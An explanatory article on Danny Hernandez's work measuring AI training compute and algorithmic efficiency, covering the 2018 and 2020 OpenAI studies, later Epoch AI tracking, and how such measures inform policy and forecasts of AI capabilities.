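# Danny Hernandez on measuring AI progress as a tool for policy

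## What does Danny Hernandez say measurement can do for policymakers?

Danny Hernandez is an AI researcher known for measuring how fast the inputs to AI progress have grown. At OpenAI, he and his co-authors estimated how much computation went into training the largest AI systems, and how much less computation a given result needed as methods improved. He thinks such figures help people outside the field, including politicians, decide how much attention AI deserves, and he wants laboratories and governments to keep producing them.

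Hernandez came to AI from forecasting. As a data scientist at Twitch, the video game streaming site, he began asking product managers how likely they thought a launch was to succeed. He also built an exercise in which staff guessed figures from the company's history and immediately saw the answers. The aim was calibration, which means that things a person calls 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time. He then advised Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, on attaching forecasts to its grants, and during that work he started to think about forecasting AI. At OpenAI he joined the Foresight team, a group of mostly former physicists who studied broad trends in machine learning. He later moved to Anthropic, where his research included *Scaling laws and interpretability of learning from repeated data*. By August 2023, when he spoke to Spencer Greenberg for Clearer Thinking's *How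 quickly is AI advancing?*, he was working on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems values that people would endorse.

The main source for Hernandez's views on measurement is *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

### The quantities involved

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, over many passes through examples, until its outputs improve. This adjusting is all arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. The count leaves out running the finished model for its users, which can take far more operations.

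Training compute can grow because people spend more money on it or because each operation gets cheaper. Operations have become cheaper through Moore's law, the long-run trend of computing hardware becoming about twice as efficient every two years. Hernandez describes this trend in operations per dollar, which doubled reliably for ordinary processors from 1960 until the 2000s. The pace then changed, and in 2020 he thought it was unclear whether it would recover.

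Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a training method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, regardless of the hardware it runs on. Computer scientists have long judged sorting procedures in a similar way. A good procedure takes about 20 million steps to sort a million entries, while a naive one takes about a trillion, and those counts are enough to show which is better. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this idea to AI by comparing the training compute needed to reach the same level of performance.

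A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's average error from its compute, size and data. Members of the Foresight team had found that language models improved very smoothly as they grew, so researchers could estimate how well a larger model would perform before training it.

In *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI post, Dario Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. Two years later, Hernandez and Tom Brown found that training a model to match a landmark image classifier from 2012 took 44 times less compute than the original had.

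### From a measured line to a decision

Hernandez starts with a debate that he thinks is unproductive. One group holds that AI is the most important technology anyone is working on because of what it will do later. Another wants to talk about what AI can do today and regards speculation about the future as unscientific. He told Koehler and colleagues that the two groups "talk past each other" because they are answering different questions. He finds the second group's position understandable, since scientists learn to work with existing evidence, while forecasting requires weighing a lot of weak evidence, which few people have practised. He made the same complaint to Clearer Thinking three years later.

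A politician listening to both groups has little to go on, and the field's own measures of progress don't help much. Hernandez and Brown give several reasons. Researchers report progress in units that outsiders cannot compare, and even plain percentages mislead. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy eliminates nearly all the errors, so it is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, which leaves more than half of them, although both are gains of five points. Benchmarks also become obsolete. Systems took 15 years to reach human level on a test of handwritten digits, while a later suite of language tests lasted nine months. Asking an expert how impressive the latest systems are is not a reliable alternative. Hernandez said in the interview that judging this well takes the same skill as directing a research programme for several years, and the people who direct such programmes disagree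 with one another.

Hernandez looks for a quantity that an outsider can follow. A measurement describes the present, so sceptics will accept it as evidence, and a series of measurements shows a trend that anyone can extend. He regards assuming that a trend will continue as one of the most reliable ways to forecast, provided the forecaster has some idea of what would stop it. He would himself find a panel of proven forecasters persuasive, but most people setting their expectations are not looking for a panel's verdict, and they can see the past trend on a graph for themselves.

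Hernandez cites Moore's law as a precedent. He argued that someone in the 1960s who knew the trend would last was ready to predict the internet and smartphones and to make 30- or 40-year investments in basic science. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, did not quite see how cheaper arithmetic would lead to smartphones. Hernandez answered that people at DARPA, the US defence research agency, had looked at a computer that filled a warehouse and asked when one would fit on a desk, then when one would fit in a pocket and at what price everybody would want it. The answer could be 20 years or 500, depending on the rate of improvement.

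The story is a good one, but it relies on a trend picked with hindsight from all those somebody might have extended in 1965. Compute is also further from what policymakers care about than the price of a computer was from its sales. Hernandez acknowledges this. A company can measure the profit it wants to maximise, but nothing comparable exists for AI progress, which he called one of the fuzzier things he had ever tried to measure, so training compute and algorithmic efficiency are proxies for it.

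Hernandez and Brown accept that AI's impact will probably be measured eventually by its effect on the economy, but they object that this evidence arrives late. About 30 years passed between the start of the information technology era and the point when more than half of American homes had a personal computer. They are interested in measures of research progress as leading indicators, available while there is still time to act.

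A number is useful, however, only to someone who has worked out what they would do about it. Hernandez recommends finding a "decision boundary", the probability at which a person would change course. People argue at length over how likely an event is but seldom ask what probability would change their decision. If a precaution makes sense at a 1% chance, people who put the chance at 5% or 20% can agree to take it and stop arguing. Koehler objected that nobody can set such a boundary without knowing what the precaution costs or how bad the event would be. Hernandez granted that those questions remain, but said the boundary depends partly on the decision-maker's own values, which don't require a forecast.

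Hernandez also discussed triggers, which are events that people decide in advance will prompt them to act. He borrowed his example from Allan Dafoe, a researcher who had resolved to work on AI policy once a machine beat the best human players at Go, and not before. Koehler wondered whether people would stick to a trigger, since the event may look unimpressive by the time it happens. Hernandez thought having no trigger was the greater danger, because people then absorb each development and conclude that they had expected it. He would treat such a resolution as an 80% or 90% commitment. He suggested that anyone who believes progress is fast should describe what the next five years would look like if it were slow, and vice versa.

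Hernandez offered all this as general advice, and his AI examples concern people deciding whether to work in the field. Applying it to governments is a small extension, which Hernandez and Brown come close to making when they write that efficiency only doubling every five years would be a widely understandable sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. At the rate they had measured, efficiency would increase about thirteenfold in five years, so an official who wrote down "twofold" in 2020 as the mark of a slowdown could not easily have explained away that result later.

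### Who does the measuring

In the interview, Hernandez credits the case for government measurement to Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy. Clark had been arguing that governments could measure AI progress and would be strictly better off if they did, because they would have better information, be more able to understand later developments, and have useful connections in industry.

Hernandez described his role as supplying examples. Some measurements require AI research that a government would struggle to do, so a laboratory does them and shares the results. He hoped officials would then begin "tracking some of the things we think they should track". He and his colleagues therefore wrote blog posts for every sort of decision-maker, which put the main finding in the first lines and included a graph. OpenAI staff could also take the material to the people they most wanted to reach, including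 the congressional committees where two of them had testified.

*AI and Efficiency*, OpenAI's post presenting the 2020 results to general readers, put the benefit to policymakers in more practical terms. By following efficiency, they could get a sense of what it costs to deploy a given AI capability and how that cost will change. OpenAI also promised to keep a public record of the most efficient models on two benchmarks, and invited other researchers to submit results. The largest public database of AI models now belongs to Epoch AI, a research organisation whose *AI scaling* page listed more than 3,700 models in November 2026.

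If laboratories supply the examples, the companies whose progress governments would be watching have a large say in how that progress is measured. No one mentions this difficulty in the interview, but Hernandez was alert to it elsewhere. When he and Brown cited a benchmark that showed very fast gains in optimisation software, they warned that the head of a company selling such software had designed it and had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

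### What he asks governments to do

Hernandez thought one policy lesson was clear. If the largest experiments need ten times more compute every year, university researchers cannot keep up, so they drift towards different questions from industry's and lose the ability to check its results. He told Koehler and colleagues that governments should look at giving academics large amounts of compute. He compared this to physics, saying "I want academics to have particle accelerators too", and thought it would be odd for all the accelerators to be in private hands.

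Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the recommendation before Hernandez did, in a 2019 addendum to *AI and Compute*. They urged policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming so expensive. The addendum is easy to confuse with the original post because both are on the same web page and 80,000 Hours lists all six people as authors of the whole. Hernandez and Brown, however, credit the growth figure to Amodei and Hernandez and the funding advice to Sastry and his co-authors.

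The advice rests only partly on the measurement. Koehler pointed out that everyone already knew private firms had more resources than universities. The graph added the rate at which the largest training runs are growing, which suggests the problem will get worse quickly if nobody acts. But it contains no estimate of academics' resources, so the gap is an inference, if a safe one. The recommendation that public money close the gap depends on a separate judgement about the value of having outsiders check industry's work.

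He was much less sure what the compute trend implies about the future of AI. "You should have this measurement in your arguments somehow," he said, but he added that it was not clear where. He had taken it as a modest reason to expect faster progress. Someone else could reasonably conclude the opposite, because if compute has been driving progress and its growth must end, progress will slow when it does. He also urged listeners to give real weight to the view that AI is advancing slowly. He thought the best argument for that view was that researchers mostly measure progress on problems other than the ones that matter most. In the efficiency paper, he and Brown declined to say whether any of their trends would continue.

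Hernandez also did not connect measurement with restraining AI. On slowing AI down, he said that a world capable of that much coordination "sounds amazing", but that it seemed so far away that he generally left it out of his thinking. When Koehler raised working with governments to regulate AI hardware, Hernandez said that policy and forecasting could both use people who had built chips, and that he had yet to see anyone with that background working in policy.

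Neither of the two long interviews mentions compute thresholds (amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer) or any scheme for licensing large training runs. The efficiency paper and the two OpenAI posts do not propose them either. The thresholds Hernandez does discuss are probabilities at which a person decides to act. In 2023 he told Clearer Thinking that AI policy was a field where capable people could be useful, but he did not say which policies they should pursue.

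## How did he measure compute and algorithmic efficiency?

AI researchers often don't report how much compute they used, so for OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, Dario Amodei and Hernandez had to work it out from other details in the papers. They expressed the results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. They measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than chip speed or the size of data centres, because they thought it was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

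### Two ways to count operations

The more accurate method starts from the model's design. A neural network consists of connections, each of which multiplies an incoming value by a stored number and adds the result to a running total, so a connection costs two operations. Running an example forwards through the network produces an output. The training software then works backwards to find how each stored number should change, which takes about twice as many operations again, so training on an example costs three times as much as the forward pass alone. An epoch is one pass through the whole set of training examples. The total is therefore:

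training compute = multiply-add pairs per forward pass × 2 × 3 × examples × epochs

AlexNet is the image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. It performs about 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs per image, and its creators trained it for 90 epochs on 1.2 million images. Training therefore took about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Where a paper did not describe the model in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez estimated compute from the hardware. They multiplied the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the training time and a utilisation rate, which accounts for chips running well below their peak in real use. For graphics processors (GPUs), they usually assumed 33% utilisation, based on their own experience. AlexNet's creators reported training it for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations per second, so the estimate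 is 2 × 1.58 trillion × 5.5 days × 0.33.

OpenAI reports 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by the first method and 0.0058 by the second. (Multiplying the rounded inputs gives 0.0056 and 0.0057.) The methods agreed less well on some other systems. For Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design, one method gave 22 petaflop/s-days and the other 31.

Amodei and Hernandez confirmed most of their figures with the original researchers and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. A single assumption could cause an error that large. For example, one of the largest entries, at 79 petaflop/s-days, is a translation system. Its production version had 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the research version but went through it once instead of ten times. That implies 10 to 100 times the compute, and they used the geometric mean, about 32.

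### A 300,000-fold increase

The chart in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) shows 15 systems, starting with AlexNet and ending with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. The line of best fit doubles every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold each year. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

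Better chips account for some of the growth, but most of it came from developers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most of the results used one to eight GPUs. Over the next two years, large projects used 10 to 100.

An error of a factor of two or three has little effect on a trend this steep. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, and a threefold error is about one and a half doublings. Even if the first and last points were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time would stay between roughly three and four months.

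The choice of systems matters more. Amodei and Hernandez picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough information to estimate it, so their trend line follows the most compute-intensive work in the field. They also listed influential results that used very little compute. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017. Later that year, AlphaGo Zero used nearly 20,000 times as much.

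AlphaGo Zero used an exceptional amount of compute, even for a large project. Hernandez and Brown later estimated that its successor, AlphaZero, used 4.4 times less, so a comparison ending with AlphaZero would show about 68,000-fold growth. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes AlphaGo Zero from its trend line as an outlier.

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) repeated the analysis on more than 120 systems, using the same two methods. It found a doubling time closer to six months since 2010, or fourfold growth a year instead of tenfold. Epoch concluded that analyses based on OpenAI's figure had been biased towards rapid progress by about a factor of two. Epoch also had to guess utilisation and often assumed 10%, which would make a hardware-based estimate less than a third of what Amodei and Hernandez would have calculated. Compute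 still grew far faster than Moore's law, so the broad finding holds, but the 3.4-month doubling time came from 15 chosen systems and is a poor basis for extrapolation.

In the 2019 addendum to the OpenAI post, Sastry and his co-authors extended the comparison to earlier decades. They found that compute doubled about every two years from the perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1959, until 2012. Many of the old papers omit details of the computers used, so they aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Epoch's larger collection supports the result, with a doubling time of about 20 months before modern neural networks became dominant. The booms and busts usually described in histories of AI hardly show in these figures.

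### The same accuracy for less compute

The 2018 figures measure how many operations developers used, but not how much each operation achieved. Hernandez and Brown studied the second question in 2020, with Hernandez leading the research.

The level of performance they held fixed was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An answer counts as correct in this test if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The target is the score of a public re-implementation of AlexNet, whose creators had originally reported 83.0%. Hernandez and Brown compared 16 designs, training most of them from public code, and counted the operations up to the epoch in which each one matched AlexNet. Six held the record in turn:

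| Design | Date | Epochs needed | Operations per image (billions) | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

Every design trained on the same number of images per epoch, so the saving depends only on the number of epochs and the operations per image. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, which multiplies to 69.3 billion. EfficientNet took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, which multiplies to 1.56 billion, or 44 times less. Most of that gain came from learning in fewer epochs. ShuffleNet had instead saved compute by doing much less arithmetic per image, while GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic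 per image as AlexNet but needed less compute overall. Newer designs were not always more efficient. VGG-11, from 2014, needed about 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

A 44-fold saving in seven years means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training run 11 times cheaper over that period, and the two gains multiply. Hernandez and Brown attribute the improvement to techniques such as sparser connections, shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and automated searches for better designs. They did not try to measure exactly how much each technique contributed, because the gains may combine in unpredictable ways.

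The figure of 44 is less solid than it looks. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its creators had stopped there, the same calculation would have given a 30-fold saving. The intermediate figures are also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the software makes at each step. Hernandez and Brown lowered it gradually for the later designs instead of in sudden drops, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. They kept AlexNet's original schedule, and EfficientNet's figure came from its own developers, so the change affects the intermediate figures more than the final one.

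Other choices made the estimate too low. Nobody had tuned the later designs to reach AlexNet's level quickly, and tuning could only have increased the compute saving. The count also covers only the final training run. An automated search for a good design can use far more compute than training the design it finds. The Neural Architecture Search project used about 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

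By counting operations, Hernandez and Brown deliberately left out much of what makes training cheaper. For a harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of a 2015 design called ResNet-50, they found that the operations needed fell tenfold over about four years, with efficiency doubling every 17 months. Entrants to a public competition called DAWNBench cut the cost of reaching the same target 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year. The dollar figure also reflects newer chips, better use of them and cheaper cloud services, so it is a better guide than the operation count to what a buyer would pay, but a worse measure of algorithmic progress.

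Progress was faster in translation than in image recognition. Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Three years later, the Transformer matched its score with 61 times less compute, a fifth of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. OpenAI lists the Seq2Seq entry as an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs researchers combine, and its compute is five times the figure that *AI and Compute* gives for a single model. Some of the saving therefore came from replacing several models with one, which is a real gain but a different kind from training one model with less compute.

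### Effective compute

If developers have more compute and each operation also achieves more, the two improvements should combine. OpenAI compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute bought more in 2019 than in 2012. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018, Hernandez and Brown calculated:

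300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

They used the 25-fold saving because their compute figures end in 2018, when ShuffleNet v2 held the efficiency record. The 44-fold saving came with EfficientNet in 2019, so using it would have credited 2018 systems with a later improvement.

Of the total gain over the period, Moore's law accounts for a factor of about seven and better algorithms for a factor of 25. The remaining factor of roughly 43,000 came from increased spending and the ability to run many chips in parallel. On these figures, algorithms contributed more than hardware efficiency but far less than spending and parallel computing.

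To explain the product, Hernandez and Brown imagine a team that enlarges 2012 models until they match the abilities of 2018 models. The team can add compute, parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and data, and do some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The efficiency gain is how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same abilities.

Nobody has run that experiment, and Hernandez and Brown call this part of their paper "more speculative" than the rest. The factor of 25 comes from small image classifiers matching a level of accuracy first reached six years earlier, while the factor of 300,000 comes from the largest systems of the day, which did things no image classifier can do, such as play Go. Multiplying the two assumes that methods improved at a similar rate for both kinds of system. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that algorithmic progress is partly specific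 to each field, and that they don't know how representative their 25 is.

They nonetheless think the estimate is probably too low. Efficiency had improved faster in translation, Go and the video game Dota 2, although the Go and Dota 2 results covered a year or less and came mostly from single research groups. They put more weight on progress that their method cannot detect. The method captures gains only after some system first reaches a level of performance, so it misses the advances that made that level attainable. Scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that played Atari games, until it matched AlphaGo might have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, and none of that saving appears in their data. They suggest that new capabilities might represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more.

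This argument is plausible, but it makes the estimate hard to check, because the missing gains would be too expensive to observe. Hernandez and Brown suggest instead extrapolating from scaling laws to estimate how far older methods would have had to grow. The 7.5 million figure is best read as a demonstration that the two trends multiply. It deserves less weight than the 44-fold saving, which anyone with the code and a few GPUs can test.

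### Keeping the count up to date

Hernandez and Brown wanted researchers to report training efficiency routinely. This would take little extra work, since every experiment already produces a learning curve showing how performance improved during training. The promised public record opened in April 2020 as a repository, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), with a folder for contributors' supporting calculations.

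The effort stalled almost at once. As of January 2025, the repository's last change was on 1 June 2020, seven weeks after its creation. A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's repository contains the same 12 entries as the launch post, none for a model later than May 2019, and its folder for calculations holds only a placeholder. The contact address was Hernandez's own at OpenAI, which probably hindered the effort after he moved to Anthropic.

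Nobody corrected the numbers either. The table lists the compute needed for ResNet-50-level accuracy as falling from 17 teraflop/s-days (thousandths of a petaflop/s-day) to 0.75. That is a reduction of nearly 23-fold, but the table lists it as tenfold. The mistake is small, and an active community of contributors would probably have caught it.

A similar idea was much more successful as a competition. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight GPUs of a specified type. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Because the contest is scored on time, it rewards better use of the chips as well as better algorithms. The model is also far smaller than those that leading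 laboratories sell.

Epoch AI has taken over most of the tracking of compute. Its database began as the data collected for the 2022 study of compute trends. Epoch AI now searches automatically for new models every week and aims to add major ones within two weeks of release. A record can include a model's developer, number of parameters, training data size, hardware and estimated cost. The database has no column for algorithmic efficiency, which researchers have to work out by comparing models of equal performance.

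Epoch AI estimates training compute with methods similar to those in the 2018 post. It counts operations where it can and otherwise multiplies chip time by an assumed utilisation, typically 30% to 50%. One of its examples is the largest version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The hardware calculation gives 7.7 × 10²³ operations and the direct count gives 8.4 × 10²³, a gap of about 9%. The model used more than a million times as much training compute as AlexNet.

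When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch uses a third method. It fits curves relating benchmark scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses those curves to estimate a model's compute from its scores. Anyone studying how compute affects performance has to exclude these estimates, because they are derived from an assumed relationship between the two. Epoch labels each record with its uncertainty: "confident" means within a factor of three, "likely" within ten and "speculative" within about thirty. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative.

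Epoch AI's database has a training compute figure for only 38% of its models and a utilisation rate for just 63 of them. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked the field to publish these figures consistently, much as Hernandez and Brown had asked for efficiency figures. Amodei and Hernandez could usually check a compute estimate by writing to the people who had trained the model, but leading companies now generally treat training compute as a trade secret.

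Anthropic made a partial exception on 4 December 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. He said outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. He accepted that publishing this information would help competitors but thought the subject too important for continued secrecy. The disclosure gives only an upper limit and does not identify the models, so Epoch still could not use it to fill in the compute column for any particular one.

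## How well do these measurements anticipate what AI can do?

People who forecast AI progress from compute and efficiency rely on up to three claims: that these inputs will keep growing at a roughly known rate, that average performance will rise with them, and that these trends can be used to predict when a particular ability will arrive. Hernandez defends the first two claims but not the third. In August 2023 he told Clearer Thinking that some dimensions of AI progress were predictable, but "not exact capabilities".

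### Growth in the inputs

By 2023 Hernandez thought growth in spending on the largest models had slowed from about eightfold a year to two- to fourfold. This was partly guesswork, because companies keep most of the figures private. The most expensive models then cost perhaps $20 million to $100 million to train, and even the slower rate would soon take that into the billions. He expected spending to taper off eventually, though not for at least a few years. He called it a safe bet that hardware and algorithms would keep improving at their current rates for 10 or 20 years.

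The spending forecast has held up so far. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts compute growth for the most compute-intensive models at fivefold a year. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, fivefold growth means that spending and longer training runs together contribute about 3.3-fold, which is within Hernandez's range. However, these averages cover many years before 2023, so they only partly test a forecast made that year.

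A count of operations also leaves out how efficiently chips perform them. Newer chips can work with less precise numbers, which makes each operation cheaper, and engineers put great effort into keeping chips busy. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this work matters as much for cost as reducing the number of operations, yet never appears in the count. Hernandez left it out on purpose, so the objection applies more to anyone who uses operation counts to predict what a budget will buy. Savings may also be counted twice, because a company that adapts its training software to a chip with less precise arithmetic may credit the saving to algorithms while outsiders credit it to hardware.

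### Average performance

Hernandez told Clearer Thinking that a plot of a model's average error, or of "a big average of benchmarks", is a very straight line. Results on any single test are much noisier and harder to extrapolate. He therefore used effective compute to judge the size of the next general improvement. GPT-3 had perhaps 300 to 600 times the effective compute of its predecessor, GPT-2. ChatGPT and Claude came another two years after GPT-3, and he expected a jump of similar size every two years for as long as the trends held.

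He thought these steady gains would feel sudden to users. Speech recognition had improved for years while people found it frustrating, then reached about 95% accuracy and became broadly useful. Language models had just reached a similar threshold, so he expected the next improvement of the same size to be more interesting than the last.

This is a rough measure. In the interview, Hernandez gave growth rates of two- to fourfold a year for spending, a doubling every two years for hardware and a doubling every nine to 16 months for algorithms. Together, these rates imply an increase of about 20- to 200-fold over two years, which is smaller than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

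*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that averages behave as Hernandez described. It combines 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, giving each model a single capability score and each benchmark a difficulty. The gap between the two predicts how well a model does on a benchmark, following an S-shaped curve from failing almost everything to passing almost everything. Hard tests can therefore be used to compare models that easy tests no longer distinguish. The capability scores are calculated without information about compute or dates, yet they rise by roughly the same amount each time compute multiplies by a given factor. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

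Compute is a much weaker guide to any one model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while algorithms that developers share brought a 7.5-fold gain. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the further training a model receives after learning to predict text. Ranking the two models by training compute alone would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead.

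The most serious objection is that the tests may not cover the tasks that matter, which Hernandez considered the strongest argument for expecting slow progress. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, he gave the example of sample efficiency, or how few examples a system needs to learn. Game-playing systems often practised for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, whereas some economically useful problems come with only ten or 100 examples. Hernandez and Brown also cite a warning from the researcher Katja Grace that progress is probably faster on problems with good measures than on others. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism.

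Hernandez replied that larger models also generalise better. GPT-3 improved when it saw a few examples of a task, and the benefit grew with model size. In separate research, he found that models' ability to apply what they had learned to a different kind of data improved predictably with scale. He suggested economic value as another check, noting that neural networks had earned almost nothing in 2008, but by 2020 a language model was helping with about 15% of Google searches. These are good reasons to expect some progress on unmeasured tasks, but they don't show how much.

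### Particular capabilities

Hernandez helped write the fullest account of why particular abilities are hard to predict. He is the second of 30 authors, and one of three core research contributors, on a paper from Anthropic by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They compare general performance to seasonal averages and specific abilities to daily weather. Their examples come from published results for models of different sizes, measured in parameters:

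| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (DeepMind's Gopher) | under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing scores 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs that solve a set problem (a Google model) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

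The improvement may look sudden partly because of how researchers measured it. They tested addition on no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters and gave no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so they could have missed steady improvement. The jump would still have surprised a policymaker following those scores.

Some abilities stay hidden because nobody thinks to test for them. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked which would reoffend. They chose the task because they oppose using language models this way. Their largest model, which nobody had built for this task, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used by US courts. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones,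 a worse ratio than COMPAS's 1.92.

In 2020 Hernandez said that human brains look mostly like chimpanzee brains scaled up about fourfold, although he knew that others dispute this. If so, a modest increase in compute can sometimes make an enormous difference, and nobody knows in advance where such thresholds lie. More recently, AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics. In 2023 Hernandez observed that they were worse at solving novel maths problems than at recalling facts. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a record on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capability index, though it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. The compute trend had not indicated which skill would lead.

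Hernandez came closest to predicting when AI would reach a given capability when he told Clearer Thinking that there was at least a 10% chance, within about ten years, of general systems that could do every job at Anthropic, including his, at least as well as the staff. He called this the company's published view and said that others already put the chance higher. The ten years run until 2033, and no single outcome could refute "at least 10%", but the signs since then favour a higher number. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This shows AI helping staff at a laboratory, which is well short of replacing them.

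The 2022 paper's policy advice follows from this mixture of predictability and surprise. Ganguli and colleagues wanted developers to invest in red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour before release. They asked funders to support tools that search for unknown abilities instead of only running fixed tests, and called for a systematic study of abrupt jumps, including whether anything gives early warning of them. In their experience, jumps affected a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They argued that governments should monitor the capabilities of deployed systems, support independent auditing and explore turning voluntary good practice into standards and law. They also repeated Hernandez's case for giving academics compute, adding that the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build, while a leading language model cost $1 million to $10 million to train.

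### How fast do methods improve?

Effective compute is only as reliable as the estimate of algorithmic progress used to calculate it, and recent estimates disagree widely. An influential 2024 study of 231 language models found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Researchers have since tried several other approaches.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models rather than of training them. They multiplied archived prices by the amount of text each model processed on a benchmark, which gave the cost of achieving its score. For the best-value models, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they kept only models that anyone can download and run, since competition should hold those prices close to cost, and divided out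 the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining decline was about threefold a year. On a science test, the full price decline ranged from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest group of models to 31-fold for the strongest.

Ho and colleagues estimated training efficiency from their capability scores, using the equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The result is very sensitive to k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly reduction in compute, and estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold reduction.

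Anson Ho, who led that study, reviewed the evidence in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI and found estimates with error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Few models have both a known training compute and a comparable score, and researchers fill the gaps with questionable assumptions. In one of his earlier models, Ho assumed that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given date, and a critic calculated that correcting this could lower the growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, including post-training.

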